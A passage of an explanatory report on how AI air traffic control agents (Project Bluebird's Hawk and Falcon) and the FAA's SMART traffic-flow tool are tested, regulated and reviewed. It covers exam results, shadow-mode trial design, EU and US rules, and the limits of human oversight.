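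Rank correlations also don't reflect differences in strictness. If one instructor grades three runs fully, mostly and partly achieved, and another grades them mostly, partly and not achieved, rho is 1 even though they disagree on every run. This is a minor worry because Carvell and colleagues found similar results with a measure that counts such differences. A shared bias is harder to rule out, since instructors could agree closely and all be too harsh or too lenient with machines. Their agreement also doesn't show that the exam predicts how an agent would handle real traffic.

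### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk is a decision tree. Its developers wrote the rules from training materials, interviews with experts and instructors' comments on the practice exercises. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

Falcon describes each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints with a flight level at each. It improves the plans with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which draws candidates

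x = m + σz,

where m is the current best guess, σ is the step size and z is a random vector. The algorithm scores the candidates, moves m towards the best ones, and adjusts σ and the distribution of z so that it searches further in directions that have brought improvement. According to Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Falcon first looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector. It then finds the aircraft that this plan affects, and the aircraft that those affect in turn, and optimises all their plans together. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance.

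Both agents took the exam in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. In the individual runs, Hawk scored higher on controlling, since its rules imitate techniques that instructors teach. Falcon tends to produce a highly optimised path rather than an orderly, repeatable one.

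In January, Hawk let three aircraft miss their exit levels, one of them by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk hadn't tried to circle that aircraft to give it time to descend. The developers changed Hawk's rules to prioritise exit levels, spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level.

One of the January failures came partly from a lack of computing speed. Richard Cannon of NATS explains in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation industry association CANSO, that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with a real-time exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon doesn't name it, but it was probably Falcon, because Hawk has no planning horizon to shorten. An offline simulation that waits for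 the agent to finish its calculations would have hidden this problem. Carvell and colleagues report no second exam for Falcon.

Hawk's improvement is evidence that instructors' comments help developers, but it may overstate how well Hawk would do on new traffic. The researchers describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk apparently took the same ones twice, and its developers read detailed reports on its mistakes in between. The reported changes to Hawk are general rather than fixes for particular aircraft, which makes it less likely that the developers tuned it to the exam. A third exam with new exercises would show whether the improvement carries over to new traffic.

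### Why an agent can fail on safety without losing separation

The assessor wrote that Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, but that in several situations "safety was not ensured". Hawk also had no losses of separation, but the assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

NATS teaches its trainees a fail-safe standard called "ensuring separation", which means that aircraft must stay separated without further instructions, even if a pilot responds late, the wind differs from the forecast or an aircraft climbs slowly. Carvell and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that has to climb through another's level. The safe choice is to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed.

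Here is an invented example of what a count of losses would miss. Aircraft A is at flight level 280, and its pilot wants to climb to 340. Aircraft B is level at 320, and the two will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in three minutes. A normally climbs at 2,000 feet per minute. The table gives A's height relative to B after three minutes for two possible clearances.

| What happens | "Climb to 340" | "Climb to 310" |
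|---|---|---|
| A climbs at 2,000 feet per minute | 2,000 feet above | 1,000 feet below |
| A climbs at 1,500 feet per minute | 500 feet above: separation lost | 1,000 feet below |
| The pilot starts the climb a minute late | Same level: separation lost | 1,000 feet below |

The direct climb works only if everything goes as predicted. In the exam it always does, because the simulated aircraft move without random variation. A test that counted losses of separation would therefore record none for either clearance, no matter how many times it was run.

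An instructor can see a fault in a clearance the first time an agent issues it, but random variation may not expose the fault even after several attempts. If one aircraft in twenty climbs too slowly for the direct clearance to work, an agent that issues it ten times has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of no failures.

The direct climb scores better on the other common measures. It burns less fuel because A reaches its cruising level sooner, and it takes one instruction where the safe method takes two. A scoring rule that combined losses of separation, fuel and number of clearances would therefore rank the unsafe choice higher, and an agent trained on that rule would learn to make it.

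Developers can write the stricter standard into the score, for example by checking whether each clearance stays safe if an aircraft climbs slowly or responds late. The twin's automatic score already does something similar, using what Pepper and colleagues call "assured-safety indicators". Carvell and colleagues plan to refine such measures by comparing them with instructors' comments. The instructors' judgement is the better evidence until someone publishes how often the indicators agree with it.

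### Results since August 2025

Pepper and colleagues write that the project has developed five mature agents, using rules, search, optimisation and machine learning, including reinforcement learning. They report exam results only for the rule-based and optimisation agents, and no learned agent has a published MBT grade.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on a platform for assurance cases, describes a "plausible near-future scenario" in which a learned agent has passed MBT and is now recommending clearances to a human controller in live operation. It could easily be mistaken for a report of something that has already happened.

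Pepper and colleagues also describe current agents as close to human proficiency in routine scenarios, but the published grades don't fully support this. Hawk is satisfactory in three of the four competencies and fails the most important one. Trainees take this exam near the start of their training, and Hawk's version leaves out the radio work.

More recent observations gave similar results. Procter and colleagues had human controllers comment aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling.

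In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The speed difference was 12 knots, which closed the gap by only 1 nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers thought the risk negligible. In another, Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading long after a human would have let it resume its own route. Both interventions were unnecessary, although in the exams Hawk had left too little protection against uncertainty. Wider safety margins alone would not fix Hawk, because they would lead to more unnecessary interventions.

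The controllers found Hawk easier to understand than Falcon, whose plans covered many aircraft at once and were hard to follow. They also trusted an agent less when they saw it repeat a mistake. These findings are preliminary and come from a qualitative study without grades, so they can't show whether either agent has improved since its last exam.

### How shadow mode would work

The exams use a fictional sector and hand-made traffic. The project's next step is to run an agent on live traffic over England without letting it affect any real aircraft.

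Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025, describe the plan for 2026. An agent would receive the same kind of real-time information as the controllers at London's area control centre in Swanwick. It would send its instructions to the aircraft's digital copies in the twin, and the researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. Data would flow out of the operations room through firewalls, and none could flow back.

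The team had already tried part of this with recorded traffic. An agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above it in the same simulation and then commented on the agent's work. The Alan Turing Institute called the results promising, but Karp and Iannotta give no figures. The controllers also pointed out errors in the twin, such as aircraft entering a sector where they wouldn't in reality.

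By January 2026, the project had access to a live stream of operational data, according to Keane and colleagues. Live data create problems that recorded data don't have:

- Records arrive late, incomplete or in a different format. The team wants to compare the live stream with the historical record of the same period, and to issue a warning if the data become too old.
- Developers can remove emergency and military flights from recorded data beforehand. In live operation, the software has to notice when traffic leaves the operational design domain and warn the agent.
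- A live trial has only the forecast wind, not the later reconstruction that moves aircraft in historical simulations.

The live trial could be too easy if the forecast that the agent sees also moves the simulated aircraft, because the agent would then have exact wind data, which no human controller has. The developers could restore the uncertainty by adding an artificial error, since the digital twin accepts generated winds.

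### What live traffic can't show

Suppose a human controller leaves a flight on its route and the agent turns its digital copy 20 degrees to the right. At 450 knots, the real aircraft and the copy are about 13 nautical miles apart after five minutes. The radar records only what followed from the human's decision, so the researchers have to rely on the twin to find out what the agent's decision would have caused.

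The agent's traffic picture soon differs from the human's, even if the two usually make the same choices. If they agree nine times out of ten, the chance that their traffic pictures still match is 35 per cent after ten decisions and 12 per cent after twenty. Once the pictures differ, the human and the agent are responding to different situations, so comparing their decisions one by one no longer makes sense.

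Let Y(h) be the measured result of the human's decision, such as the time a flight takes to cross the sector. Let Y(a) be the result the agent's decision would really have had, and Ŷ(a) the result in the twin. The comparison the researchers can make is

Ŷ(a) − Y(h) = [Y(a) − Y(h)] + [Ŷ(a) − Y(a)].

The researchers want to know the first bracket, which is the real difference between the two decisions. The second bracket is the simulator's error, which they can't measure because nobody carries out the agent's decision.

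For example, a flight might take 12.0 minutes to cross the sector under human control, while its copy in the twin takes 11.6 minutes under the agent. If the researchers also run the human's clearances through the twin and the crossing takes 11.5 minutes, the twin makes this flight 0.5 minutes too fast. The agent is then probably 0.1 minutes slower than the human, although comparing it with the real flight made it look 0.4 minutes faster.

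Simulating both the agent's and the human's decisions is a sensible correction, but it relies on the twin's error being the same for both. That is reasonable when the agent issues a familiar clearance slightly earlier than the human. It is much less certain when the agent does something controllers rarely do, and a trial would be most informative for those decisions.

Neighbouring sectors add another distortion because their traffic follows real radar data. Controllers there arrange this traffic around the real aircraft, not its digital copy, so if the copy comes too close to another flight, the cause may be the trial's design rather than the agent's mistake. Counting only what happens inside the agent's sector would avoid most of these false conflicts, but would also hide any problems the agent passes on to neighbouring sectors.

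The researchers could instead reset the twin to match the real traffic every few minutes and ask the agent for a new decision each time. Every decision would then start from a real situation, and simulation errors would have little time to grow. However, the agent would never deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, so this version couldn't test planning.

The instructors' safety standard avoids part of the problem, because a controller can judge whether a clearance ensures separation by considering the present traffic and a realistic range of what might happen next, without knowing the eventual outcome. Instructors could therefore grade an agent's clearances in shadow mode as it issues them, at least until its traffic differs too much from the real traffic. A live trial could also show whether the agent keeps up with real data feeds and how it handles a wider range of weather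 and traffic than the exams contain.

### Whether the live trial has taken place

As of October 2026, no published source reports that the live shadow trial has taken place. The team may have run it without announcing it, but the available documents describe it only as a plan.

When the University of Exeter announced the £13.75 million project in 2021, the aim was more ambitious: to produce the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. Cannon later told IBTimes UK that the team aimed to run live shadow trials by the end of the project in 2026. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still listed a live shadow trial among the project's aims and said the twin's ability to handle live data was under development. NATS gives no trial results on its project page, and the 2026 study by Procter and colleagues used simulated traffic. The agent's "live trial" that Cannon mentions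 in the CANSO interview is the exam in the simulator.

The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that regulating an autonomous controller would take a very long time, so even if the trial succeeded, the team planned to look next at nearer-term uses such as decision support. In the United States, the FAA has chosen an advisory role for its new SMART software. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) describes it as a tool for the managers who plan traffic flows, not the controllers who separate aircraft.

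How controllers would work with a Bluebird agent is still undecided. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, outline two possibilities, based on observations in two UK operations rooms and interviews with controllers. The agent could recommend clearances that the human accepts or rejects, or it could control the sector while the human supervises and steps in when necessary.

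Hawk's safety failures would matter in both cases, but more under supervision. A controller who has to approve "climb to 340" can notice the problem before the aircraft moves. A supervisor has to notice it among all the clearances the agent is issuing, and may be out of practice. UK controllers have to control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector. Procter and Rouncefield suggest that supervisors continue hands-on work and rotate between roles to keep their skills from declining.

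## What regulators ask for, and how the FAA introduced SMART

Regulators in Europe and North America expect developers to test AI before it helps run a power grid or an air traffic system. None of their main rules or guidance documents sets a numerical threshold for how closely a simulator must match reality. The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of the other documents are advice. The FAA has introduced SMART, its AI tool for planning traffic flows, apparently without publishing any simulation results.

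### Electricity under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places detailed duties on high-risk systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. A learned load-shedding controller like PNNL's would probably count as one. GridOptions may not meet the Act's definition of AI, because it relies on conventional search and optimisation.

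A system that only makes recommendations can still be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but the provider must document why the exemption applies.

Providers must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test a high-risk system against them before it goes into service. The training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the conditions in which the system will work. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust, and its instructions for use must state its accuracy.

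The Act leaves numerical thresholds to providers and technical standards. A provider could specify that its controller must restore the voltage after 99 per cent of simulated faults, and meet that threshold in a simulator that doesn't model air conditioners stalling. The threshold means little unless the provider can also show that the simulator represents the loads well enough.

Article 60 allows providers to test such systems in real conditions before they reach the market. The national market surveillance authority must first approve the provider's test plan. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

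Shadow mode and advisory use easily meet that last condition, but closed-loop load shedding can hardly meet it. Its commands take effect within a tenth of a second, so operators can't disregard them and can only reconnect customers afterwards. Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests would therefore have to supply most of the evidence for such a controller.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that entered into force that month had postponed them. For systems in electricity supply, the new date is 2 December 2027.

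Most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to AI covered by the EU's aviation safety law. Instead, EU lawmakers must take those duties into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

### EASA's guidance for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications. It is guidance, not law. In Keane and colleagues' summary, Level 1 systems assist humans, Level 2 systems work with them as a team, and Level 3 systems act partly or fully unsupervised. The objectives that apply depend on the level and on who uses the system.

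Keane and colleagues place Project Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, because the agents can choose and carry out actions while a human keeps some power to override them. The London digital twin on its own would arguably be Level 1, since it only shows what a clearance would do. Regulators could therefore set different requirements for the same trajectory predictor, depending on whether a human or an agent uses its output.

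The concept paper asks developers to define the operational design domain and show that their data cover it. In a hypothetical example, a developer divides the domain into four seasons, three traffic levels and five wind conditions, which gives 60 combinations. Data from one summer can cover at most 15 of these, regardless of the number of flights. The developer then has to collect more data or claim a narrower domain.

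EASA uses the term learning assurance for the planned steps that give confidence in a trained model. They include checks on the data, the training process and the model's performance on data it hasn't seen. The paper mainly addresses supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of data. Its guidance suits the twin's trajectory predictor better than a reinforcement learning controller, whose actions determine which situations it meets.

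In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this kind of guidance into detailed specifications and accepted ways of complying with them. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, is a step towards rules but doesn't itself bind developers.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates UK air traffic control, already recommends assurance cases for safety requirements. Keane and colleagues expect the CAA's AI guidance to resemble EASA's, and they used EASA's concept paper for their own assurance case. They found no ready-made pass marks and argue that the right metrics and thresholds depend on what the system is used for.

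Aviation regulators do set numerical targets for some finished systems, as with ACAS X in Europe. These targets limit how often the system may fail in the test, but meeting them doesn't show that the test resembles real traffic.

### North American guidance and one binding policy

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for future policy. It recommends introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once it is in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Simulation results for a learned system therefore describe the version that goes into service, but a learning system may change after the test and behave differently. Grid Mind's developers, for example, updated its training twice a week.

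NERC has published an advisory white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. NERC's binding modelling standards apply to the grid models themselves and contain no pass mark for an AI controller tested on them.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners of critical infrastructure to consider first whether they need AI for the task, test the AI, keep humans responsible and make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails.

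US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget when they use AI. The memorandum classifies AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact, according to a letter to the FAA published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026). Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment with independent review, and give operators enough training.

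The policy may not cover an advisory tool. Its general definition concerns AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, and an agency could argue that its staff make the decisions and treat the software's output as only one of several factors. The lawmakers asked the FAA whether it had classed SMART as high-impact and, if not, requested the written determination that the policy requires.

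| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law; duties for electricity from December 2027 | Tests against thresholds set in advance, representative data, accuracy and robustness |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | A defined operational design domain, learning assurance, representative data |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Detailed specifications based on such guidance |
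| FAA roadmap | Guidance | Gradual introduction, starting with low-risk uses |
| NERC white paper | Guidance | Care in using AI for real-time operations |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Guidance | Testing, human responsibility and fail-safes |
| M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | Testing before deployment, independent review and training for high-impact AI |

### What SMART does

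Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) predicts where too many flights will need the same airspace or airport at the same time, and suggests other routes or departure times. The FAA's fact sheet of the same name describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

Suppose a storm cuts a sector's capacity from 40 aircraft an hour to 30, and airlines have planned 36 flights for that hour. Traffic managers must delay or reroute six of them. With a reliable forecast two hours ahead, they can do this while the aircraft are still on the ground. If the forecast is wrong, they may delay six flights unnecessarily or reroute them into the storm.

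SMART bases its forecasts on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Published descriptions don't explain how it turns its forecasts into routes, so it is unclear how much of the tool is learned and how much is conventional optimisation.

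SMART's developer is Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston company that competed against Palantir and Thales for the work, as The Air Current reported. The FAA announced the contract on 22 June 2026 in *MODERN SKIES*. SMART is an extension of Flow Management Data and Services, a new data system for the FAA's national command centre, and the contract covers both. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* puts the contract at nearly $876 million over 12 years.

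### From Washington to the whole country in 50 days

The FAA had planned to begin with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Daleo's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Limited use began on 21 September around three airports in the Washington region, 13 weeks after the contract announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA announces the contract |
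| 21 September | Limited use begins around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports |
| October | The FAA adds the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions |
| 10 November | The FAA extends SMART to all 22 en route control centres |
| 1 December | The FAA's head tells Congress that validation is still under way |

The nationwide expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, as 24 House Democrats pointed out in a letter on 24 November. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised to "slow roll" the tool and said travellers might not notice a change by Christmas.

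Several people review a recommendation before it affects a flight:

1. FAA specialists in Washington examine SMART's output and decide what to forward.
2. The FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, receives their recommendations and sends them to individual air traffic control facilities.
3. Managers at each facility accept or reject them.
4. The airline can accept or decline a new route for its flight.

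The first three steps come from AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, and the fourth from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

SMART is used in an advisory role, as GridOptions is. Its reviewers may have less time than TenneT's operators, who plan the evening before, but they usually have far more than a controller who has to separate two aircraft.

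### What the FAA has published about testing

By early December 2026, neither the FAA nor ASI appeared to have published a simulation study, a shadow-mode comparison or an error rate for SMART's forecasts. The FAA's SMART fact sheet does not mention testing. At the launch, the agency said it would add functions while it continued to test the platform, train employees and assess the results. According to Davis, officials later said SMART had gone through phased operational testing, training and assessments before it expanded beyond Washington, but they gave no data.

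The FAA may have done tests that it hasn't released, and ASI had an earlier product to build on. KUNR notes that SMART is similar to Flyways, which ASI built for flight dispatchers and which Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the technology "commercially proven" in the FAA's contract announcement.

Experience with Flyways is useful but incomplete evidence about SMART, and it is most useful on data feeds and route calculations. An airline dispatcher plans one company's flights and can treat the rest of the traffic as given, but a recommendation that helps one airline may not help if the FAA makes it to all of them. In a hypothetical case, a gap between two storms can take 20 aircraft an hour and 15 are already using it. One airline can safely send three more, but if six airlines each send three, 33 aircraft arrive in an hour, which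 is 13 more than the gap can take.

FAA adviser Steve Fulton said airline operators were telling the agency, "You're going too fast", according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*. Airlines for America, the major carriers' trade association, still supported the programme publicly.

### Objections and replies

Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched. "The FAA should not use my constituents as guinea pigs," he said. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that he had been told controllers had no part in designing SMART and received no training before its adoption. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased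 some of his concerns, but that in October he was still asking for feedback from controllers and independently verified testing.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and therefore declined to judge the tool's effect on its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. This is not evidence that the software is unsafe, but it matters for testing. Working controllers found errors in the London twin that its developers had missed, and TenneT's operators rejected topologies that had passed every calculation.

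More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that some frontline staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk evaluation, how it had measured the accuracy of the AI models, and how SMART performed in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages.

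The FAA's main reply is that people make every decision. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the agency said that SMART can't replace air traffic controllers or take control of an aircraft. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI". Buckendorf told KUNR that the software does the computation while the traffic manager decides, and he invited critics to come and look at it.

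These replies deal well with the fear that software will steer aircraft into each other, but they don't show that the recommendations are good. Some of the criticism is also imprecise. A group of lawmakers worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, but that term refers to language models making up false statements. A forecasting model is more likely to fail by giving a wrong number, such as 28 aircraft in a sector that will have 40, and a plausible wrong number may be harder to notice.

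### Results and audits since October

The FAA reported on 10 November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, with a total saving of about 30 hours of flying time. Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. The FAA's technology chief, Rebecca Guy, said one reroute had saved an hour.

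The FAA doesn't appear to have explained how it calculated the savings. The comparison requires a prediction of how long a flight would have taken on its original route. Project Bluebird's planned shadow trial also has to use a prediction for one side of its comparison.

Choosing the route with the shortest predicted time can also overstate the savings. Suppose ten alternative routes would all take exactly as long as the original, and the software's predicted times have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The chosen route will then look about 7.7 minutes faster on average, although it saves nothing. Using the actual flight time for the new route removes this error, but the prediction for the original route may still be wrong. The average also leaves out any delay that a reroute causes to other flights.

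On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. They wanted it to check the FAA's safety assessments, its plans for testing and certification, and whether it had measurable standards for reliability, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. They set no deadline, and by early December the GAO had apparently published no findings.

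In their letter of 24 November, the lawmakers called the expansion a rollout of a "largely untested system" and asked for the validation data and the FAA's plans in case SMART failed. The FAA declined to comment publicly and promised to answer the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure forced the FAA to stop flights nationwide for more than four hours. Bedford told Congress that a contractor's technician had been installing a router in Arkansas and that a flood of messages then overloaded old copper lines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). The timing caused suspicion about SMART. The FAA ruled it out as a cause because it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic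 control system, AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports.

At the same hearing, on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. He said it had expanded the tool because airlines and others wanted to try it on routes outside the Washington region. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford pointed to a safety officer working on the project and to the tool's separation from controllers' systems. He named no benchmarks, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

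It is reasonable to expand a trial to collect evidence from more routes, since storms and traffic differ across the country. But without a stated pass mark, a trial can't fail, and its organisers can choose afterwards which results to count.

### Which errors a reviewer can catch

Human review works best when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A traffic manager in Atlanta may know that a sector is short of staff that afternoon, or that pilots have just reported turbulence on the suggested route, and can reject the suggestion. Almost any reviewer should also notice if the software proposes a route through closed airspace.

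Errors in shared data are much harder to catch. SMART brings many data streams together in one display, so its reviewers may rely on the same weather forecast as the software. If the forecast places a storm 40 miles too far west, a bad route planned from it will look sensible to everyone who checks it. This limits the value of adding reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of all bad recommendations, independently of one another. Then 12.5 per cent get through. If one bad recommendation in five comes from an error in shared data that none of the reviewers can see, 30 per cent get through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125).

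Reviewers also have no recommendation to check when SMART fails to predict an overloaded sector, and staff who have come to rely on its warnings may look for such problems less often themselves. Reviewers can miss combined effects too. For example, managers at six facilities could each approve a few sensible reroutes that together overload a seventh.

People also tend to accept automated advice too readily, especially when they are overworked, and the FAA is short of thousands of controllers. The lawmakers raised this tendency, known as automation bias, in their October letter. An acceptance rate doesn't show whether reviewers are accepting advice too readily. In the table's invented example, two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them harmful, and both accept 86 per cent, the same rate as the Atlanta facilities.

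| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations rejected | 40 | 7 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 100 | 133 |
| Harmful recommendations accepted | 10 | 43 |

To tell the two apart, the FAA would have to know which recommendations were harmful, for instance by planting bad ones in a simulator.

A bad recommendation usually does limited harm, because controllers still separate the aircraft. This is a good reason to demand less evidence for SMART than for an agent that issues clearances. But a reroute can increase a controller's workload. The October letter asks whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, which matters because the manager who approves a reroute doesn't have to handle the extra aircraft.

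### Evidence that advisory use still needs

The forecasts are the easiest part to test. Without affecting any flight, the FAA could run SMART on past days, using only the data available at the time, and compare the predicted sector traffic and weather with what happened. Bedford told Congress about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. A replay of that day would show whether SMART would have predicted the storm's movement early enough to do that, and replays of many other days would show how often it predicts storms that never arrive.

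Shadow mode would then test the forecasts on live data, including late and missing records. The results would be easier to interpret than those from a shadow trial of an air traffic control agent, because forecasts of storms, or of traffic under existing plans, don't depend on whether anyone follows SMART's advice.

Measuring the benefit of the recommendations requires comparing flights that received them with similar flights that didn't. The FAA could take recommendations that reviewers have already approved and choose at random which ones to send. Suppose it did this with 180 flights, half in each group, and flight times on comparable routes had a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The standard error of the difference would be 20 × √(2/90), or about 3 minutes, so a real saving of 10 minutes would be easy to detect. If reroutes affect other flights, the FAA would have to randomise whole days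 or regions instead, which would take longer.

SMART outages need separate tests. SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, so controllers should keep their displays if it stops working. But if planners trust SMART enough to fill sectors closer to their limits, an outage during a storm could leave staff with more aircraft than they would have allowed without it. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, testers could switch SMART off under those conditions and measure how long traffic managers take to restore a safe margin.
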